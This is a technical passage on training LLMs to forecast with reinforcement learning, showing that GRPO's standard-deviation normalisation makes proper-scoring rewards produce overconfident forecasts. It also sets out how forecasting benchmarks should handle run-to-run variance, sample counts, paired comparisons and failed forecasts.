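For a yes-or-no event under the Brier reward, suppose the model's forecasts lie close to r, with a small standard deviation σ. If the event happens, the reward is −(1 − p)², which has slope 2(1 − r) at p = r, so the rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − r)σ. If it doesn't happen, the reward is −p² and the standard deviation is about 2rσ. Ignoring ε, the target becomes

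πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − r)).

If both the true probability and the current report are 0.7, this is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.845. Training therefore pushes the model towards a more extreme forecast even though its current one is correct.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the sampled forecasts are 0.65 and half are 0.75. Under the Brier score, 0.75 scores better by 0.06 if the event happens and worse by 0.14 if it doesn't. Weighted by probability, the gain and loss are both 0.042, so the undivided rewards give the model no net push away from 0.7. Dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage into +1 or −1. The higher forecast then gets +1 70% of the time and −1 30% of the time, so training pushes the model towards it.

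The target also changes as the model's report moves towards it. The formula multiplies the odds of the current report by the odds of the event, here 7 to 3. Once the report reaches 0.845, the target becomes 0.927, and once it reaches 0.927, the target becomes 0.967. Repeated updates therefore push the report towards 1 for any event more likely than not, though more slowly for an event with a 51% chance, and towards 0 for any event less likely than not.

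The log reward, like any smooth, strictly proper score, gives the same target when the spread is small. This is because every such score makes r the best report when π = r, which requires the slopes of the reward under yes and no to be in the ratio (1 − r) to r. Bereket and Leskovec had suggested that the overconfidence would extend to other strictly proper scores but left the general case open.

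In mathematics problems, the division doesn't distort the target in this way, because a single answer has all the probability. This may be why the distortion went unnoticed until people used GRPO on uncertain events.

#### What happened in training

Bereket and Leskovec first tested a minimal model that could choose any whole percentage from 1 to 99 for events in 20 categories. When they trained it on the log score with the division, it learned to predict 1% for every category with a true chance below one half and 99% for the rest. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell.

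| Experiment | Calibration error with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated events | 0.239 | 0.002 |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 |

Accuracy at a threshold of 50% was almost the same either way, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the damage.

According to Ye and colleagues, when there are more than two outcomes, the division can sharpen the forecast, flatten it or shift probability between options. In their experiments, it sharpened forecasts. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, with groups of 16 samples and compared versions with and without the division on 3,188 forecasts. The Brier scores in the table range from 0 to 2, and an unusable answer gets 2.

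| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

Under the Brier reward, unusable answers account for about half of the 0.090 difference in the Brier score. Without them, the scores are about 0.714 and 0.672. Under the log reward, nearly all of the difference comes from the probabilities. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were valid in both versions, they still found significantly better scores without the division and no significant difference in accuracy. Their confidence intervals account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

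The theory assumes the evidence is fixed, but in training each sample runs its own searches. The match between the predicted and observed sharpening therefore supports the explanation well, but it is not an exact test of the formula.

This problem also complicates earlier evidence that outcomes are too noisy to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and rewarded a small model according to a randomly drawn outcome. After training, the model gave the original answer about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for a model rewarded on the answer itself and about 67% for one rewarded only for correct formatting. But Levy had kept the division, which pushes such probabilities towards 0 or 100. In an October 2026 note, Levy regrets keeping it and says this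 weakens the thesis's results on learning from outcomes.

Levy had more success using prices from the prediction market Polymarket as the target instead of outcomes. Every sample for a question has the same price as its target, and the price isn't a random yes or no, so the division can't skew the balance between two outcomes. But this trains the model to match the market, including the market's errors.

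#### The full AlphaBet system

Without the division, Ye and colleagues' complete system, AlphaBet, reduced GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.626. AlphaBet trains on forecasts made at several dates before each event resolves. Training on one date per event lowered the score only to 0.668.

Murphy's agent design, applied to the same untrained model, scored 0.671. That is the score of the average forecast from four runs, while AlphaBet's figure is the average score of separate runs. Only Murphy's design benefits from averaging forecasts here, so AlphaBet's lead would probably be larger if both did.

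To find where the improvement came from, Ye and colleagues gave the articles found by the trained and untrained versions to several models that couldn't search. AlphaBet's articles improved the Brier score by 0.011–0.016. Using the trained model instead of the untrained one on the same articles improved it by 0.058–0.060. So most of the gain came from better turning evidence into probabilities. Part of the gain may come from steadier forecasts, since every report received its own score.

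### Five proper scores as rewards

Strictly proper scores all favour the same honest report, but they differ in how strongly they penalize particular errors. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained the five versions of GPT-OSS-120B compared earlier to test whether these differences matter. For each reward function, it drew eight samples per question and subtracted the group's mean reward from each sample's reward, without rescaling the result. It used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing.

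The log and Beta(2,8) scores are most sensitive to errors at low probabilities, and the Beta(8,8) score is most sensitive to errors near one half. The Brier and spherical scores are more evenly sensitive across probabilities. Training with any of the five as the reward improved the Brier score, as the earlier table showed.

The paper also splits each improvement into contributions from bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the rest. The split assumes that normal distributions underlie the forecasts. The last three columns give each contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's estimated Brier score, with positive numbers for improvements.

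| Reward | Log score | Calibration error | AUC | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Log | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

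Reduced bias accounted for the largest part of the improvement under every reward, though only barely for Beta(8,8). In the test set, 28.5% of the events happened, and the trained models gave many more low forecasts than the untrained model, so much of what they learned may have been that most events in such questions don't happen.

Most conditions had only one training run, so small differences may be luck. The researchers repeated only the log and Brier conditions, with three random seeds each. The Brier-trained models had Brier scores between 0.1635 and 0.1682. That range is wider than the spread among the four best rewards in the main comparison. On average, the log-trained models had a slightly better Brier score than the Brier-trained models, 0.1651 against 0.1662, and the same AUC. The log-trained models still had the better log score, and the Brier-trained models still had more information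 but also more bias and noise. Average answer length also varied with the reward, from about 360 tokens with the spherical score to about 2,700 with Beta(8,8), so the comparison doesn't hold computing effort fixed.

The paper suggests that a model with little bias but more noise may suit users who average repeated forecasts, while a steadier model may suit those who act on a single forecast. Averaging helps only with noise that changes from run to run. A misleading pattern that recurs on every run also counts as noise in the split between bias and noise if it is unrelated to the outcome, but averaging can't remove it.

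By the split, for example, the Beta(8,8) model was noisier than the untrained model, but it gained less than half as much from taking the median of five runs. The gain should be smaller if rewarding samples separately makes runs steadier. Choosing a reward for a system that will average its runs therefore requires a direct estimate of σ² from repeated runs on the same question.

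## Designing an evaluation of model probabilities

Run-to-run variance also affects which of two finished models looks better. Suppose model A's limit forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.160 and its run-to-run variance σ² averages 0.030. Model B's limit forecasts are worse, at 0.170, but its runs vary less, with an average σ² of 0.005. Each model's expected score when k runs are averaged is its limit score plus σ²/k.

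| Samples averaged, k | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.175 | B |
| 2 | 0.175 | 0.1725 | B |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.1717 | A |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.171 | A |
| Limit | 0.160 | 0.170 | A |

The scores are equal when 0.160 + 0.030/k = 0.170 + 0.005/k, which gives k = 2.5. B therefore has the better score with one or two samples, and A with three or more.

Someone who will run the model once and act on the answer should choose B. A service that averages three or more runs should choose A, and so should a developer who wants the better limit forecasts. An evaluator should therefore decide which use to test for before seeing any scores. Otherwise, they could easily settle on the k that favours a model they prefer.

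Comparing raw scores with unequal k can mislead for every target. If the evaluator runs A once and compares it with an old five-sample result for B, A scores 0.190 and B scores 0.171, and B's lead of 0.019 is larger than at any equal k. With three samples of A and twenty of B, the models appear tied at 0.170, although A's limit forecasts are better by 0.010. Going from one sample to five improves A's score by 0.024 even though the model is the same. The evaluator can avoid these problems by drawing the same number of samples from every model or by adjusting all the scores to a common K with the correction described earlier.

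It also helps to publish both a single-run score and an averaged or corrected one. Both come from the same runs, so the second requires no extra sampling. With the two scores and k, readers can estimate the score for any number of averaged runs. For model A with five samples, the single-run score is 0.190 and the averaged score is 0.166. Their difference is (1 − 1/5)σ², so σ² is 0.030 and the limit score is 0.160. A reader who plans to average ten independent runs can therefore expect a score of 0.163.

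### Stated probabilities or votes

For most forecasting questions, the evaluator should ask the model to state a probability. Votes make sense if the product itself counts votes, or if the model answers questions well but can't state sensible probabilities.

The case against votes is strongest when events are unlikely, as many are on these benchmarks. In Murphy's two sets of market questions, only 14% and 11% of the events happened. Suppose an event has a 2% chance and a model's runs state 1% or 3% with equal probability. The stated probabilities have a variance of 0.0001, while votes with a yes rate of 2% have a variance of 0.0196, so it takes an average of 196 votes to match the variance of one stated probability. Ten votes would all be no 82% of the time, giving a forecast of 0%, and otherwise the forecast would be at least 10%.

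A vote from a search agent also costs about as much as a stated probability, because the agent does the same research for either. In *Forecast-Dojo*, forecasts by proprietary models with search tools and no memory of earlier dates cost between $2.74 and $5.85 each. At $3 a run, 196 votes would cost nearly $600 per question.

### More questions or more samples

With a limited budget, extra samples per question mean fewer questions. The best balance depends on where the random error in the benchmark score comes from.

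Take the simplest case, in which the evaluator scores every run separately and averages all the scores. Let V_Q be the variance between questions in the expected score of a run, and let V_R be the average variance of single-run scores within a question. (V_R differs from σ², which is the variance of the forecasts themselves.) With N independent questions and k samples on each, the benchmark score has variance

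(V_Q + V_R/k)/N.

More questions reduce both parts, while more samples reduce only the second.

For the model that gives 0.5 or 0.9 on events with a 70% chance, the two parts happen to be equal. Its runs score 0.25 or 0.01 if the event happens and 0.25 or 0.81 if it doesn't. The average scores in the two cases are 0.13 and 0.53, so V_Q is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.0336. The variance around those averages is 0.7 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.28², which is also 0.0336.

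Now suppose each question costs c_Q to write and resolve, and each run costs c_R. A budget C buys N = C/(c_Q + kc_R) questions, so the variance is

(V_Q + V_R/k)(c_Q + kc_R)/C.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k, V_Q c_R k and V_R c_Q/k. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives the best number of samples:

k* = √(V_R c_Q / (V_Q c_R)).

If questions are free, the formula gives zero, so in practice each question should get one sample. If a question costs nine times as much as a run, the model above should get three samples per question.

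Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive this rule in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* and apply it to programming tests. They had 16 models attempt 99 problems five times with each of two prompts, and found that about 80% of problems had the same result on all five attempts. For the typical model, even unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. Repetition was worthwhile once a problem cost more than about 3.5 runs, and five runs were optimal only when a problem cost about as much as 88 runs. However, small errors in choosing k hardly matter. If problems cost a tenth of what was assumed, using five runs would widen the interval by 9%.

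Forecasting agents seem to vary somewhat more from run to run. Across 12 configurations of Murphy's agent, differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variance in single-run scores, and differences between configurations for 2.7%. The remaining 35.1% includes both run-to-run variation and differences in how well each configuration suits particular questions. V_R is therefore at most about 0.56 times V_Q, and unlimited repetition would narrow an interval by at most 20%. Murphy analyzed absolute errors, so the split for Brier scores may differ.

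When questions are cheap to get from a prediction market and each run costs several dollars, the best design under the formula is one run per question on as many questions as possible. But a live benchmark has a limited supply of questions. Once all of them are in use, extra money can only buy more samples per question, which can't reduce the variance below V_Q/N.

The corrected score needs at least two samples per question, but the same reasoning otherwise applies because its variance within a question falls roughly in proportion to 1/k. If the evaluator draws a second sample only on a random subset of questions, a subset of 200 is enough to estimate model A's σ² of 0.030 with a standard error of 0.003, provided that A's errors are roughly normal and equally variable on every question.

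#### These questions or new ones

The width of a confidence interval also depends on which questions the result is meant to cover. If the evaluator cares only about the questions on the benchmark, the only randomness comes from the runs, and the variance is V_R/(Nk). If the result should extend to similar new questions, the variance also depends on V_Q. Zhou and colleagues point out that treating all Nk runs as independent gives the wrong interval in both cases. In their data, the resulting interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set.

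Forecast-Dojo reports its main results with the standard deviation of each model's four benchmark-wide scores, which is mostly between 0.002 and 0.012 for agents with search. These standard deviations measure how much the scores vary between runs, but not how much they depend on the choice of events. The paper did resample events to test the benefit of fine-tuning a model, and found an improvement of 0.176 with a 95% interval from 0.139 to 0.214.

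Four scores are also too few to estimate a standard deviation well. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* recommends computing the variance within each question and averaging those variances over questions. In its simulation of 100 questions with five runs each, the estimate from the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the question-level estimate.

The question-level method needs its own correction because the variance across questions of the k-run average scores overstates V_Q by V_R/k, for the same reason that the Brier score of an average forecast is too high. With five runs on a mathematics test, ignoring this excess caused a typical error of 70% in the estimated question noise between two models, even with 2,000 questions.

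### Comparing models on the same questions

Two models that answer the same questions face the same outcomes, so much of the question noise cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. For forecasts p_A and p_B, the difference between their Brier scores is

(p_A − y)² − (p_B − y)² = (p_A − p_B)(p_A + p_B − 2y).

If two models give similar forecasts for the same question, their scores differ little whatever the outcome. Suppose each event has a 70% chance of happening, and one model always forecasts 0.7 and the other 0.6. Their Brier scores have variances of 0.0336 and 0.0084, so the difference between the scores has a variance of 0.042 if each model gets its own set of questions, but only 0.0084 if they share questions. Using separate sets would therefore take five times as many questions per model to estimate the average difference as precisely.

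Murphy's agent had a Brier Index of 73.3 on all the questions, while the rival system Grok 4.20 had 70.5 on the half it forecast. On that half, Murphy's agent scored 71.9. Comparing the systems on the same questions therefore halved the gap to 1.4 points, which chance could easily explain.

Pairing doesn't remove run-to-run variance, which then makes up a larger share of what is left. Let the forecasts of 0.7 and 0.6 now vary between runs, each being 0.1 higher or lower with equal probability. For the first model alone, V_R is 0.0084, a quarter of V_Q. In the paired difference, the run-to-run parts of both models add up to 0.0172, about twice the question part of 0.0084. If a question costs ten times as much as a run, the best k rises from 1.6 for scoring the first model to 3.2 for comparing the two. (Each extra sample in the comparison costs two runs.)

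This helps reconcile the small benefit that Zhou and colleagues found with the more favourable findings in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. That paper compared many pairs of models and found that run noise usually exceeded question noise. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the smallest detectable difference was about 11 percentage points in an unpaired comparison and 2–4 points with pairing and averaging over runs. Temperature also matters, since Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 where they could, and in the other paper question noise dominated at 0.2 and run noise at 0.8. Neither paper tested probability forecasts.

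Even with pairing, detecting small differences takes many questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), whose *Foresight Arena* benchmark compares agents with market prices, calculate that an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 over the market requires about 350 resolved forecasts. Detecting an advantage of 0.01, the gap between the limit scores of A and B, requires about four times as many.

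#### Questions that share an outcome

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but many aren't, and Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can exploit this. If a benchmark contains many questions about US politics after an election that is still a toss-up, the forecaster can pick one winner and make every forecast as if that candidate will win. In the extreme case where the election decides every question, an honest forecaster scores 0.25, while the gambler scores 0 or 1 with equal probability. The gambler's expected score is twice as bad, but the gambler ranks first half the time.

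Repeated runs reveal the bet only if different runs choose different winners. A more general safeguard is to group questions by their underlying event and resample whole groups when computing intervals. Forecast-Dojo does this for its 797 forecast dates, which come from only 230 events. Murphy's belief-state comparison also keeps all of a question's resolution dates together, but it counts a question that recurs on two forecast dates as two.

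### Keeping runs separate

Each run should start in its own context. Whether it should also repeat the search depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. *RAP* (2026), a benchmark about predicting research attention, uses both designs. Its agents repeat all their research in each of three runs, while a fixed-search version reuses the same evidence and repeats only the answer. The fixed-search version isolates how well a model judges given evidence, but averaging its runs does not remove errors introduced by that evidence.

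*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) presents FABench, in which agents choose their own queries, but a given query to the news archive always returns the same results. Changes in the search engine therefore can't make one model's runs look less steady than another's. FABench's live web search doesn't prevent this, because the same query can return different results.

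The plain mean is the safest way to combine the runs, since the correction is exact for it.

### Which score to report

The Brier score is the natural choice for the main score because its penalty can be corrected exactly. An evaluator who adds a log score should report the floor on probabilities alongside it.

Brier scores from different benchmarks may use different scales. For questions with several possible answers, Forecast-Dojo sums the squared errors, while Prophet Arena, the benchmark behind *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), averages them over the answers. A forecast of 25% for each of four answers scores 0.75 on the first scale and 0.1875 on the second. The finite-sample penalty is also four times smaller on the second scale.

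ForecastBench's headline metric is now the Brier Index, which is based on the square root of the mean Brier score. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds argue that the index is strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the mean Brier score. A reader objected that on a single question the index depends only on the absolute error, which rewards extreme forecasts. The reader is right, because two metrics can rank realized scores identically and still differ on which forecast has the better expected score. Taking the square root rewards variation in the score, and the scores of extreme forecasts vary more.

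The effect is negligible on a large benchmark. For N independent questions, each with a 70% chance, the report with the best expected index is about 0.7 + 0.2/N, or 0.701 with 200 questions. The square root matters more for the correction, which the evaluator should subtract from the mean Brier score before converting that score to an index.

### When a run gives no forecast

Current benchmarks handle missing forecasts in at least three ways. Forecast-Dojo replaces an unusable answer with equal probabilities for all outcomes. FABench and RAP exclude unusable answers. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.5 for questions based on data series and the crowd's forecast for market questions.

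The way failed forecasts are scored can change what a comparison measures. In Forecast-Dojo, giving GPT-5.6 Sol a notebook of its earlier findings improved its Brier score from 0.554 to 0.546 and cut its rate of failed forecasts from 4.49% to 0.53%. If failed forecasts are scored as equal probabilities, which average 0.771, a failure rate of 4.49% adds about 0.01 to the score, more than the whole improvement of 0.008. When both versions gave a usable forecast, the one with the notebook scored 0.001 worse, so the improvement came from fewer failures rather than better probabilities.

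An evaluation that leaves out failed forecasts may score models on different questions. On FABench, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some questions, mostly political ones, and their scores exclude these. A fair comparison would use only the questions that both models answered.

If missing forecasts are replaced with the crowd's forecast, any agent that is less accurate than the crowd on market questions would improve its score by not answering them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may seem generous, but say they didn't want to give an advantage to forecasters who copy prices from the market websites. They also report that the top models answered every question.

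### What current benchmarks do

The table compares five evaluations that score probabilities with the Brier score.

| Evaluation | Runs per question | What it scores | Missing forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | Up to each team | One submitted forecast | Crowd forecast or 0.5 |
| Forecast-Dojo | 4 per date | Each run | Equal probabilities |
| FABench | 1 | Each run | Left out |
| RAP | 3 | Each run | Left out |
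| Murphy's study | 5 | Mean of the runs | Latest interim forecast (0.5 for the version without a belief state) |

None of them subtracts s²/k for its forecasts, though Yang and colleagues apply the correction to their labels. Forecast-Dojo, FABench and RAP don't need the correction if their target is a single run.

ForecastBench requires one probability per question and resolution date, which a team may produce with one run or by averaging many. This format suits a contest between complete forecasting systems, but it doesn't show which underlying model is better, because an entry can rise in the ranking by averaging more runs. The same is true of Foresight Arena, because agents commit to one set of probabilities before each deadline.

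A reversal like the one between A and B is possible on FABench because it uses a single run. Its five leading agents have Brier Indexes between 57.2 and 58.4, or Brier scores between 0.173 and 0.183. By the earlier estimate, the GPT-5.1 agent in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* had a σ² of about 0.011. Averaging five runs would improve the Brier score of an agent with that variance by about 0.009, nearly the gap between first and fifth place. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell which of the five agents would improve most.

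Scoring single runs also puts agents at a disadvantage against markets, because a market price already combines many traders' views, while a single run's score includes the full σ². In Forecast-Dojo, the best agent scored 0.546 and the market 0.498. Averaging the forecasts from the four existing runs before scoring would show how much of that gap is random error.

Some evaluations average over more questions rather than over repeated samples on the same question. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) averages its agent's accuracy over three weeks of FutureX, a live benchmark. The result depends less on one week's questions, but it doesn't show how much the agent's answers vary on a given question.

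### A checklist

1. Before running anything, decide whether the score should describe one run, the average of K runs or the limit forecast.
2. Ask for stated probabilities unless users will receive vote shares.
3. Draw the same number of samples from every model, or adjust the scores to a common K. Take at least two samples on a random subset of questions.
4. Spend the remaining budget on new questions first. Add samples when questions run out or when comparing similar models.
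5. Start every run in a fresh context, and repeat the search if users' runs will.
6. Average the probabilities, and correct the Brier score before converting it to an index.
7. Choose the fallback for failed runs in advance and publish the failure rate.
8. Compare models on the same questions, and resample whole events for the interval.
9. Publish k, the single-run score and the averaged or corrected score, along with the individual forecasts if possible.
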